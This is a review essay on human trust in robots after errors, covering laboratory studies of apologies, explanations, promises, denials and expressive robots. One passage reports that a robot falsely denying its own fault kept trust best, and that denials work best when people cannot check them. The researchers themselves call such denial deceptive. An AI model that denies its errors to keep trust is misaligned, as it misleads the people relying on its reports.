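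*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with two mobile robots and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. One participant complained that a robot "didn't come to help us" and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The participant spoke as if a colleague had deserted them, but the robot had stopped responding only because of the interruption.

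On this view, an apology can restore trust even if it contains no information about the robot's future performance. Under the tally model, such an apology should not restore trust, but "a technician has replaced my gripper" could, because it gives the worker a reason to expect fewer drops.

Most apologies convey some information, however. Tabatabaei and colleagues had a robot announce that something might have gone wrong and apologise for any trouble. Someone who hears this learns that the robot can detect at least some of its faults. Trust might then rise because of the apology itself or because of this information. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found that a sad face and an apology partly restored trust, but that result alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. A cleaner test would compare two messages that contain the same information,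 only one of which includes an apology.

If people respond to robots socially, apologies should work better from a robot that seems to have feelings. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites work by Esterwood and Robert that found this, and also found that explanations worked better when people thought the robot had intentions. An apology from a bare industrial arm might therefore have little effect.

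Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure. A social theorist would say the robot had broken its word. A learning theorist could reply that the promise had raised people's expectations of the robot, so the next failure surprised them more.

Kalluri's study is a computer simulation and includes no new data from people. The simulated workers lost more trust from a failure than they gained from a success, but their losses did not outweigh their gains over time while repair continued. Trust ended highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, even though only a third of tasks succeeded. This result probably reflects the simulation's rules more than how people forgive.

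### What caused the error

Attribution theory concerns the causes people assign to events. A cause may be in the robot or outside it, lasting or temporary, and controllable or not. If the worker blames the drop on a worn gripper, the cause is in the arm and will last until somebody replaces the part, so she should expect more drops. If she blames a patch of oil on one part, she has little reason to trust the arm less. If she learns that the firm skipped the gripper's maintenance, she knows someone could have prevented the drop, and she may blame the firm.

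Algorithm aversion may also stem from beliefs about whether the cause of an error will last. People may assume that a human forecaster will learn from a mistake and that a machine will repeat it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that people trust an algorithm more after an error if they think it can learn from the error.

Attribution theory also gives a reason to doubt that apologies preserve trust, because a robot that apologises accepts blame for the error. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a participant with high trust had an 88% chance of keeping it after the robot denied a mistake, compared with 67% after an apology and a promise. They suggest that denial shifts the blame away from the robot, but they advise against using it when the robot was at fault, since that would be deceptive.

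The theory can support opposite predictions about repeated errors. Three identical drops suggest a lasting fault, which should lower the worker's expectations more than three unrelated mishaps. But a single fault may be easy to work around, for example by wiping oily parts or placing them herself. A drop, a freeze and a misplaced part suggest that the whole machine is unreliable, which could lower her expectations more. Tabatabaei and colleagues found support for the second prediction: varied failures reduced trust and perceived intelligence more than repeats of the same one. The finding also fits expectancy violation, because a familiar error is no longer a surprise.

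This flexibility is the theory's main weakness, because a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by assuming that participants had a suitable cause in mind. To test the theory, the researcher has to tell participants what caused the error or ask them what they think caused it.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt focus more on how much trust a team needs than on how trust changes. They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. The amount required changes with the situation, so a team can have too little trust even if the robot has made no error. Most research on errors instead asks how to repair trust, which suggests that the aim is to return it to its earlier level.

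In the earlier example, a failure of weight 4 lowered the worker's trust from 0.80 to 0.57. Suppose she needs a trust of 0.50 to hand over light parts and 0.75 to hand over heavy ones. She can keep handing over light parts, but needs ten successes before she hands over heavy ones again. Restoring her trust in full would take sixteen. Alternatively, she could place the heavy parts herself and leave her trust at 0.57.

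Webb and Hunt allow for all of these responses. A team can raise trust by repairing or building it, or dampen trust when a task is becoming too hard for the robot. It can also lower the trust required by giving a person more control, which Webb and Hunt call variable autonomy. They recommend that teams agree before a mission on when control should shift between the robot and a person. An unreliable drone flying near civilians should lose some of its autonomy, while a slow rover mapping an empty building may keep all of it. Webb and Hunt would have a person make decisions that need more trust than a robot could or should earn, such as whether to keep watching a building or help a civilian leave.

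Webb and Hunt's proposal has a safety gap, because a worker can trust the arm enough to hand it a part when the arm is not reliable enough to handle that part safely. They also want robots to infer falling trust from signs such as closer monitoring and more frequent overrides, and to respond by repairing it. But if a worker is watching the arm closely because it has started dropping parts, her doubts are justified, and the gripper needs repair rather than her trust. Dampening trust is meant for such cases, but it works only if someone, or the robot itself, recognises that the task is beyond the robot's abilities. Webb and Hunt accept that the evidence for their proposed signs of trust needs strengthening. One of these signs, how closely people and robots move in step, comes from a study of 22 participants.

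| Theory | First and later errors | Human and robot partners | Effect of an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from outcomes | Later errors cost less as experience builds up (in the two-level model, they cost the same) | Same record, same trust, if starting beliefs match | None, unless it contains information about future performance |
| Expectancy violation | The first costs most | A robot's error costs more if people expect perfection from machines | Small, unless it changes what people expect next |
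| Social response | An error after a promise costs more | Similar, if the robot seems to have a mind | Restores trust even without new information |
| Attribution | Depends on whether the errors seem to share a lasting cause | A robot's error costs more if people think machines can't learn | May backfire by accepting fault; helps if the cause seems fixed |
| Trust satisficing | An error matters when trust falls below what the task needs | Same test for both, but people keep morally difficult decisions | Useful if trust is too low; giving a person more control may work instead |

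## Laboratory experiments: how far trust falls after an error and how it returns

In laboratory experiments, a robot's first error usually lowers people's trust in it, and a few successes usually restore much of that trust. How far trust falls seems to depend less on the technical kind of error than on whether the robot still finishes the job and who has to fix the mistake.

### A single error

Violette and colleagues tested five errors in their betting experiment with 326 people recruited online. Each participant bet on the robot arm or the coin before and after watching a video of the arm at work. The video showed the arm succeeding, failing, or failing and then succeeding. The researchers didn't tell participants that a person was steering the arm by remote control. The table shows the average change in perceived reliability, on the scale from −5 to +5.

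| What the arm did | Change after the failure alone | Change if a success followed in the same video |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze, then went back to its resting position | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
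| No failure | – | +1.31 |

A fall of 3.40 is large. Someone who switched from the robot to the coin, with a confidence of 2 out of 5 both times, would lower their score by four points. Losing money may have contributed to the fall, since anyone who had backed the robot had just lost 2 dollars.

The ranking of the errors is less certain. The average changes after failures have standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9, so the true average change after the stapler mistake could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.3 to +1.0. If the type of failure made no difference, differences this large would occur by chance about 3.4% of the time. Correcting for the three planned tests raised this to 6.8%, above the researchers' threshold of 5%. They call the evidence weak, although they present the ranking as a finding in their abstract.

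The thermos result also has a simpler explanation. Of the participants who watched the arm throw away a thermos and leave the bottle on the table, 42% thought it had succeeded, so they saw no mistake to forgive. The researchers added the stapler and the marker to create mistakes that people would recognise. Even then, some participants gave the arm partial credit. One who saw it bin the stapler wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall."

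Freezing did more damage in this experiment than a study by Tabatabaei and colleagues would suggest. In their study, 54 people, mostly students and university staff, each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot that placed four of the seven pieces. The robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper on a piece and carried on as if holding one. Participants who saw all three failures ranked the freeze least severe.

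The likely reason is that the puzzle robot recovered from its freeze and placed the piece, while the arm in the betting study did not finish its task. "The robot just needed more time; it finished the task," one participant explained. Misplacing a piece ranked about as badly as failing to grip one. Some participants worried that a misplaced piece would cause trouble later in the puzzle, and one said it "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". By the same logic, a factory worker might hardly mind a robot arm pausing before it places a part, but mind a great deal if it smoothly places the wrong part and she has to remove it.

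An error can lower trust even if it has little practical effect. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people used a wearable robot that helped them grip objects. They compensated for most of its grasping errors, dropping one object or fewer per trial on average. They did not take measurably longer than before or report a greater workload, but their trust in the device fell significantly.

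### Repeated errors

After the first puzzle, which contained no errors, participants rated their trust in the puzzle robot at an average of 6.66 out of 7. The average fell to 5.69 after the first failure and stayed close to that level after the second and third. This seems to support *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of repeated failures by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, which found, according to Tabatabaei and colleagues, that trust falls most after the first failure.

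The puzzle experiment can't establish this because participants rated the robot only after the first puzzle and after each puzzle with a failure, not after the error-free third and fifth puzzles. Their trust may have stayed at about 5.7 throughout, or it may have climbed back each time and fallen again, in which case the later failures lowered trust as much as the first.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* describes an experiment in which participants rated their trust more often. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. The robot succeeded once and failed once at each task. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust averaged 65.3 before participants had worked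 with the robot, 76.5 after a successful delivery and 57.0 after a failed one. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 after a success to 54.1 after a failure.

The two falls in trust, 19.5 and 20.1 points, are almost identical. This would be evidence against the idea that later errors reduce trust less if the delivery task always came first. But the paper reports a random task order and still presents the scores as a single sequence, so each fall may mix first and second failures.

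After each task, the researchers asked the 30 participants, "Would you give the robot another chance to complete a similar task?" After one failure, 27 (90%) agreed, and after two, 19 (63%) did. Some who refused pointed to "two errors in two simple tasks". This drop can be reasonable even though the robot had succeeded in half its attempts at both points, because someone who expected a good robot can dismiss one failure in two attempts as bad luck more easily than two in four.

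These figures probably overstate what workers would tolerate, because the robot had just apologised and asked for a second chance, and participants risked nothing by agreeing. They also seemed to care whether an error could be put right. When asked which task they would rather give the robot in future, 77% chose delivery over counting, and some explained that the robot could fetch the right item on its next trip. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* reports a larger experiment, with 240 people, in which participants were less forgiving after several mistakes.

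It is less clear whether a robot loses more trust by failing in different ways than by repeating the same failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues showed 18 people the same failure three times and 36 people three different failures. After the second failure, people who had seen two different failures rated the robot as less intelligent, but the difference only just reached statistical significance and disappeared after the third. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point, although the paper's abstract suggests that it did. With only 18 people in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

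The severity of the previous failure affected trust. A failure lowered trust more when it followed a freeze than when it followed a misplaced piece or a failed grip. The researchers attribute this to expectancy violation, since a mild failure such as a freeze leaves people's expectations fairly high. They highlight severe failures that follow mild ones, but the data did not show that the previous failure mattered more when the next one was severe.

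They also varied how the robot reacted to its failures. Sometimes it continued without acknowledging the failure. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to make any needed fixes. Sometimes it named the failure and, if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, corrected the error. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, both kinds of acknowledgement led to higher trust than silence, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Neither made a significant difference after a freeze.

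Each acknowledgement included an apology, which may explain part of the effect. Participants had also heard beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, which may have made its silence look worse. But acknowledging an error also had a practical benefit. One participant whose robot stayed silent complained, "I didn't know what I should do next." If a robot arm reports that it has lost its grip, the worker knows to look for the part, whatever she thinks of the arm.

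### Human and robot partners

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ching Guo (2026; not the Guo who co-wrote the tally model) compared reactions to the same mistake by a person and by a robot. Forty people aged 18 to 27 built three structures from toy blocks, following spoken instructions from either a human confederate or a humanoid robot. Those working with the robot sat back to back with it so that they couldn't see it while they worked. In the second round, the partner left a block out of the instructions and then admitted the error. Before the third round, the partner apologised, explained and promised to be more careful, and then gave faultless instructions.

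Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each round. The overall score is the average of the other three ratings.

| Rating | Partner | After a good round | After the mistake | After the repair and another good round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
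| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely | Human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| | Robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by 1.31 points for the human and 0.33 for the robot. Guo had predicted the opposite, on the assumption that people expect machines to be perfect. Competence ratings fell by about two points for both partners. The robot's overall score fell less largely because its benevolence ratings rose, meaning that participants thought it cared about them more after its mistake. They had just heard it take responsibility, and one participant remarked that it "wanted to shoulder the blame". Without the benevolence ratings, trust would have fallen by an average of 1.88 points for the human and 1.09 for the robot.

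The rest of the gap comes from willingness to rely. People began much more willing to rely on the human than on the robot, but after the mistake they were equally unwilling to rely on either, so the human lost more. In the last round, willingness to rely on the human recovered most of the way, and the robot ended about three quarters of a point behind.

Guo also concludes that trust in the human recovered less completely, since it ended slightly below its starting level while trust in the robot ended above. The robot's gain is fairly well supported, but the human's shortfall was about 0.2 points, and Guo's statistical model is consistent with no shortfall. People were still more willing to depend on the human at the end, so these results don't show that a robot is the safer partner when mistakes happen.

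Participants also talked differently to human and robot partners. Those with a human teased ("I hope you dont forget a block this time!"), while some of those with the robot asked it how it had missed the block and why it thought it was at fault. Few participants commented at all, but the questions suggest that some wanted to know whether the robot understood its error, which people would assume of a person who said "sorry, I forgot."

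Kox and colleagues found no difference between human and robot partners in a simulated military mission, where 44 students followed either a virtual soldier or a virtual four-legged robot. The hazard was an explosion a few metres ahead, which startled the students without harming them. In the missions where the partner later blamed a weak sensor, the students' average rating of the partner's ability fell from 3.9 to 2.3 out of 5 for the soldier and from 4.1 to 2.4 for the robot.

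This result is tentative for two reasons. Only 22 participants were paired with each partner, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. Participants also did not find the soldier very human-like, rating it 2.71 out of 5 compared with 2.20 for the robot, even though they had met the person controlling the soldier.

Other research has found harsher reactions to machines. Kox and colleagues cite experiments in which trust fell more steeply after errors by more machine-like partners. They also cite one in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for an error of ability but less harshly for bad intentions. *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) concludes that people forgive humans more readily than robots, although all its participants heard the wrong answers from a robot. The paper suggests that people expect greater accuracy from a robot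 than from a person or the internet.

Different expectations could explain much of the conflict between these results. In the Delft experiment, people rated the robot's competence slightly below the human's before the mistake. In the military simulation, they rated the robot's ability only slightly above the soldier's. Neither group expected the robot to be much better than the person, so neither had much reason to be more disappointed in it. People in the forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion expected more of the statistical model than of human forecasters, and they were quicker to abandon it. If this explanation is right, a worker who has heard that a new robot arm "never drops anything" should react more harshly to a drop than one who has heard that it is about as good as a new colleague. To test this most cleanly, researchers would give people different expectations of the same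 robot and then have it make the same error.

### Recovery and forgiveness

Several of these experiments support the claim that people forgive robots, but they differ in what recovered. The care robots in the table are from *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), in which robots made planned errors while washing people in bed or feeding them.

| Experiment | Errors before the last measurement | What had recovered | At stake |
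|---|---|---|---|
| Violette and colleagues | One, then two successes | Expected success, to above its starting level | 2 dollars on each earlier bet, nothing on the last answer |
| Construction tasks | One or two, each followed by an apology | Trust, to its starting level after the delivery task, but not after the counting task | Foam bricks |
| Guo | One, then an apology and a good round | Overall trust in the robot, to above its starting level; willingness to rely, to about where it began | A structure made of toy blocks |
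| *Do Mistakes Matter?* | Continuing errors | Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot, but not in the feeding robot | Contact with the participant's body |

Trust recovered most clearly in the betting study. After two more successes, 95% of participants chose the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, including most of those who had seen it fail. For this last answer, however, the researchers asked which option participants would choose in future, with money no longer at stake.

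Participants had good reason to bet on the robot again at that point, even if they still held the failure against it. Under the tally model, someone who starts with no idea how good the robot is and gives each outcome equal weight would estimate its chance of success at 60% after one failure and two successes, which is better than a coin. Participants' confidence is harder to justify, because an arm that fails 86% of the time would still succeed at least twice in three attempts about 5% of the time. One participant reasoned that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", although nobody had said the arm was repaired.

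The failure may have had a small lasting effect. People whose first video showed only a failure ended with an average score of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. Violette and colleagues treat this as a remaining gap, but everyone else had also seen three successes rather than two, so the difference may reflect the missing success as much as the memory of the failure.

The study also gives limited support to its claim that a failure does no harm if a success follows immediately. The score rose by 0.23 after a slip followed by a success, compared with 1.31 after a success alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of one point.

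Recovery in the bathing task is more surprising. Younger adults' trust fell when the errors began, then returned to its starting level even though the robot's performance did not improve. This is hard to explain if trust depends only on a robot's successes and failures. Participants may have learned that the errors were harmless and reasonably relaxed, or they may have just got used to them. Trust in the feeding robot did not recover in the same way. Similarly, a worker might stop worrying about an arm that often drops light parts into a tray but never get used to one that swings near her face.

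Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to errors. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, people worked with a robot whose eyes gave them cues. Their reported trust fell after a block of trials without errors, rose after a block that included a failure, and rose again by the next measurement. The failure itself is unlikely to have increased trust. People may become more comfortable with any robot over time, and an experiment needs a comparison group that sees no errors to distinguish this from forgiveness. Such shifts can be large. In the wearable-robot experiment, average trust rose from 69% to 86% after people first put on the device and used it.

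People may also keep complying with a robot without regaining trust in it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people meet a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. The faulty behaviour made people think worse of the robot, but it did not substantially change whether they did what it asked. Measuring compliance alone could therefore have missed that their opinion of the robot had not recovered. They may have complied out of politeness or curiosity, or because they assumed the experimenters would not let anything bad happen.

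A stricter test of forgiveness is whether trust returns without new evidence about the robot's performance. In the construction experiment, trust rose from 57.0 to 65.6 after the failed delivery, although the robot had only looked sad, apologised and asked for another chance. This is closer to forgiveness in the everyday sense, but participants gave this rating moments after the apology, and it is unclear how much of the recovery would have survived a third failure.

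There is therefore good evidence that people will often try a robot again after one harmless error, especially if they then see it succeed. The evidence is much weaker for repeated errors, and weaker still for errors that leave the person worse off.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Ethics rules explain some of the limits of these experiments. Tabatabaei and colleagues had to choose failures that could not hurt anyone or damage anything. The explosion in the military simulation was startling, but it happened on a screen. No participant had to decide whether to stand next to a machine that had just injured a colleague.

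The sessions were also short. The six tangram puzzles took about half an hour in total, and each round of the Delft task lasted five to seven minutes. Even the construction sessions, at 90 to 120 minutes, were much shorter than a shift. Experiments this short can show that trust rebounds within minutes, but not whether a worker who has gone back to handing parts to an arm will still be uneasy about it the following week, or whether she will stop checking its grip after a month without a drop.

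Most participants were students, and none of the people in the puzzle experiment had worked with robots before. Trained workers might be less forgiving because they know what an error can lead to, or more forgiving because they know which errors matter. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite some evidence from more experienced people. Logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more over time as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. Professional dancers grew to trust an unpredictable robot once they could anticipate its habits. In another experiment, trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. In these cases, trust seems to have grown because people learned how the system behaved rather than because it stopped making errors.

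Giuliani and colleagues point out that researchers in this field try to control every variable to make events predictable. This makes it easier to attribute a change in trust to a particular error. But it also means that the experimenter decides when the robot fails and makes the failure easy to see, and that the robot usually works perfectly afterward. On a factory floor, a worker may not know whether the robot arm dropped the part or she let go too early, and the arm may drop the next one too.

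Error rates are the hardest limitation of these experiments to overcome. The puzzle robot placed 24 pieces in a session and failed three times, a rate of about six failures an hour. Dropping a puzzle piece is not a safety failure, but ISO's limits on dangerous failures can be millions of times lower, a difference too large for any plausible adjustment to remove.

A reliable robot makes errors too rarely to study in short laboratory sessions. Suppose an arm handles twenty parts an hour and drops one in 10,000, which is still far more often than safety functions may fail. In half-hour sessions, an experimenter would need about a thousand participants to see one drop on average. Experimenters therefore make robots fail often, so participants never have the months of uneventful use that would precede an error in a reliable system.

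That history could change the response in either direction. In the tally model, very high trust takes longer to recover fully, but a long record makes a single error count for less. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

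## Laboratory experiments: what a robot's apology, explanation or appearance changes

A robot's makers decide what it says after an error and how human it looks, and both can affect how much trust people regain in it. What the robot says seems to restore belief in its goodwill more easily than belief in its competence, and can do so even when the robot is no more reliable than before.

### Forms of trust repair

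Most experiments compare apologies, explanations, promises and denials. The examples below come from *Having the Right Attitude*, by Esterwood and Robert. In that study, participants checked boxes that a robot brought them in a virtual warehouse.

| Response | What it expresses | After bringing the wrong box | How it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Regret | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | The person forgives the robot, as they might a colleague |
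| Explanation | The reason for the error | "I see, that was the wrong serial number" | The person can judge whether the error will recur |
| Promise | An intention to do better | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | The person looks ahead and sets the error aside |
| Denial | A rejection of fault, often with blame for something else | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong" | The person puts the cause outside the robot |

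Esterwood and Robert expected the effect to depend on what people already thought of robots. They based this on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when experience contradicts a belief. A worker who likes robots and sees a robot arm drop a part can either think less of robots or find a reason to discount the drop. A promise or an explanation gives her such a reason. An apology confirms that the arm was at fault, and a denial may also make the arm seem dishonest. So promises and explanations should work best on people who already like robots.

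A robot can also repair trust through its actions. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that corrected its own mistakes without asking regained more trust than one that waited for permission or did nothing. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf compared apology, denial and compensation. Denial made people the most uncomfortable, whether the robot had shown a lack of competence or of integrity.

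Messages with the same label can contain different information. The warehouse robot's "explanation" named the error but gave no cause. In the hospital-delivery experiment, the long explanations gave a cause and a remedy, such as a smudged camera lens that a staff member had since cleaned. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a long explanation had a 10% chance of moving someone from low trust to high. An apology with a promise had a 4% chance, and a short explanation or a denial had none. Even the long explanation was about half as likely to restore trust as one successful delivery. All these estimates are rough because the experiment had so few participants.

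### Three errors

The best-known comparison of the four responses is *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence about equally well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. Denials did worst on all three.

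In the University of Michigan's announcement, Robert said that the results supported the adage "three strikes and you're out". But people may still trust the robot enough to keep working with it, even if their trust has not fully returned. The results also don't show that anything special happens at the third error.

In the smaller experiment in *Having the Right Attitude*, 100 participants each checked ten boxes, and the robot brought the wrong one on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Participants rated their trust just before and just after each error. For a fifth of them, the robot stayed silent after its errors. Compared with people whose robot made no errors, this group lost a similar amount of additional trust each time (1.08 points at the first error, 0.93 at the second and 1.00 at the third).

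These are large effects, between 1.4 and 1.8 standard deviations. The robot's choice of response, including silence, mattered much less. It explained about 9% of the variation in lost trust after the first error, 5% after the second and 2% after the third, and the differences between responses were not statistically significant after any of the errors. The researchers also counted any rise in trust as no change, so their measure could not show whether a message left someone trusting the robot more than before.

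It would have been strange for trust in this robot to recover fully, and someone whose trust never returned to its starting level may just have learned how reliable the robot was. The robot was right 70% of the time. Under the tally model, someone who starts with no opinion and weights every box equally would estimate its reliability at 75% after two correct boxes, just before the first error, and at 64% after the third error.

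The announcement also warns that a robot may lose people's trust "in a way that can not be recovered". To test this, researchers would need to have the robot work well for a long time after its errors, but in the smaller experiment only one box remained after the third error.

The evidence on prior attitudes is mixed. After the second error, promises protected trust better among people who liked the idea of working with robots, and may have been the worst response for people who did not. This fits the dissonance theory. But the pattern did not appear after the first or third error, and it did not appear reliably with explanations after any error. Esterwood and Robert suggested, after seeing the results, that people were still forming an opinion at the first error and revising it at the third. With only 20 people per group, however, the pattern could easily be chance. Participants' general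 tendency to trust was a more consistent predictor, related to how much trust they lost at all three errors.

A third warehouse experiment, *Do You Still Trust Me?*, also by Esterwood and Robert, supports the idea that words affect perceived goodwill more than perceived competence. In preliminary results from 164 people, the robot's response significantly affected ratings of its integrity and benevolence but not its ability. Promises led to the highest ratings of benevolence, and explanations to the highest ratings of integrity. No robot in the experiment stayed silent after its error, so the results can show which message did better but not whether any of them repaired trust.

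Denials did badly in the warehouse experiment, but in the hospital-delivery experiment they were the best way to keep high trust from falling. This may be because participants could check only the warehouse robot's claim. If so, denials work best when people are least able to tell whether they are true. The warehouse robot insisted that it had picked the correct box while a monitor in front of the participant displayed the correct serial number. The delivery robot said that nobody had been there to receive the medicine, which participants could not check.

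Earlier research was just as inconsistent. In their 2022 review of experiments on robots, Esterwood and Robert counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they did not, and one in which they made it worse. They later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared some form of repair with none. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that repair had a statistically significant effect and that apologies and explanations worked best. But Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". An average can hide messages that work well in some situations and backfire in others, but this one gives designers little reason to expect much from a generic apology.

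### An error or a choice

If words mainly affect whether people believe a robot means well, it should matter whether the robot caused harm by accident or by taking a risk with someone's safety. Kox and colleagues tested this in their simulated military mission. The partner, a virtual soldier or robot, guided each student around one explosive, then led them towards another, which went off.

Each student completed two missions and heard a different explanation in each. In one, the partner admitted it had advised the student badly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it added that it knew it had put the student in danger. The table shows average ratings out of 5 for the soldier and the robot combined.

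| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | Just after it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner admitted an error, its ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity all rose. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, but ability recovered only just over a third of the drop. After the partner said it had chosen speed, ability rose, integrity barely changed, and benevolence fell below its level just after the explosion.

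The results for benevolence are the most convincing. The ratings were nearly the same just after each explosion and then moved in opposite directions, so the explanation almost certainly caused the difference. The rise in ability ratings is harder to interpret because it was similar after both explanations, and every group received one. The students may have rated their partner's ability higher only because they had calmed down.

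Kox and colleagues had expected the admission of error to do less for perceived ability, since it revealed a weakness. They suggest that the students heard it as an apology, or that they did not blame the partner for its sensor. One student wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." Excusing the partner in this way makes less sense for a robot with a built-in sensor than for a soldier who can pick up a better detector. A worker who blames only the gripper when a robot arm drops a part should still expect the arm to drop the next one.

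The researchers had also predicted that people would excuse errors more readily in a human and risky choices more readily in a robot, but they found no sign of either. They think this may be because both partners were virtual. People may find it harder to accept risks taken by a machine that, unlike a real soldier, can't die in an explosion.

It is also unclear how the students' opinions would have affected their behaviour. The researchers had told them to stay close to their partner, so the students could not show distrust by taking another route. They liked the partner less when it had put speed first, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. Soldiers might also be more sympathetic to a partner that put the mission first.

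### A robot that refuses to help

Sometimes a robot has a good reason not to help. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game in which they could put out some fires alone but needed a robot's help with others. Halfway through, the player called the robot and it did not come. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The rest learned that the robot had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions, the robot was actually helping someone where the player could not see, and it became available again after 30 seconds.

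Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game. In the group without an explanation, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 at the refusal and recovered to 6.21 by the end. In the group with an explanation, it fell from 7.95 to 4.74 and recovered to 7.89. The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop, even though players saw it at the moment of refusal. But the players who received it then regained almost all the trust they had lost, while the other group regained about half.

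Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal and think about the reason later. The robot's return may also have mattered, because players who knew about the evacuation could see the robot as a colleague coming back after an emergency, while those who had read "I'm busy" did not know why it had left or whether it would leave again.

A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, gives less support for the explanation. Average scores fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 6.35 points without an explanation and 5.79 with one, so the questionnaire shows little difference between them. The paper treats the result as evidence that the explanation helped because only the first fall was statistically significant. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of its effect may have come from rudeness rather than the missing information.

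Before the game, attitudes to robots were unrelated to trust. Afterwards, people with more negative personal attitudes to robots reported less trust (a correlation of −0.38). This fits Esterwood and Robert's idea that attitudes matter more once something has gone wrong, but it was the only clear correlation among the eight the researchers examined.

### Expressive and human-like robots

A robot's manner may also affect how people react to its errors. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied this with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. One group met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while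 listening, and the other met one that spoke the same words but stayed still.

Each man completed three rounds. In each round, he chatted with Pepper, picked the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised his ranking, and he could then change his mind. Pepper made no errors in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

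The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and influence by how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's advice. They also recorded activity at the front of the brain and took saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding.

Errors cut Pepper's influence by more than half, and trust fell sharply for both versions. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity also rose in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. In that group, men with higher oxytocin levels trusted Pepper less and followed its advice less often. The researchers conclude that the higher levels were a sign of vigilance rather than affection.

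Accounts of the study differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in it fell faster and further. But *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the researchers, reports that errors damaged both trust and influence, whether or not Pepper was expressive. It says expressiveness changed how participants' brains handled the errors.

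The claim that expressiveness makes errors more damaging therefore seems to rest mainly on a chain of correlations from brain activity to oxytocin, trust and influence, which appeared only in the expressive group. Krueger describes these analyses as exploratory. The errors also came at the end of a long session, when participants may have been tired. A check that varied the order supported the pattern only weakly. All the participants were men, and Pepper's errors were breaches of manners and logic, so the results may not apply to a robot arm that drops parts.

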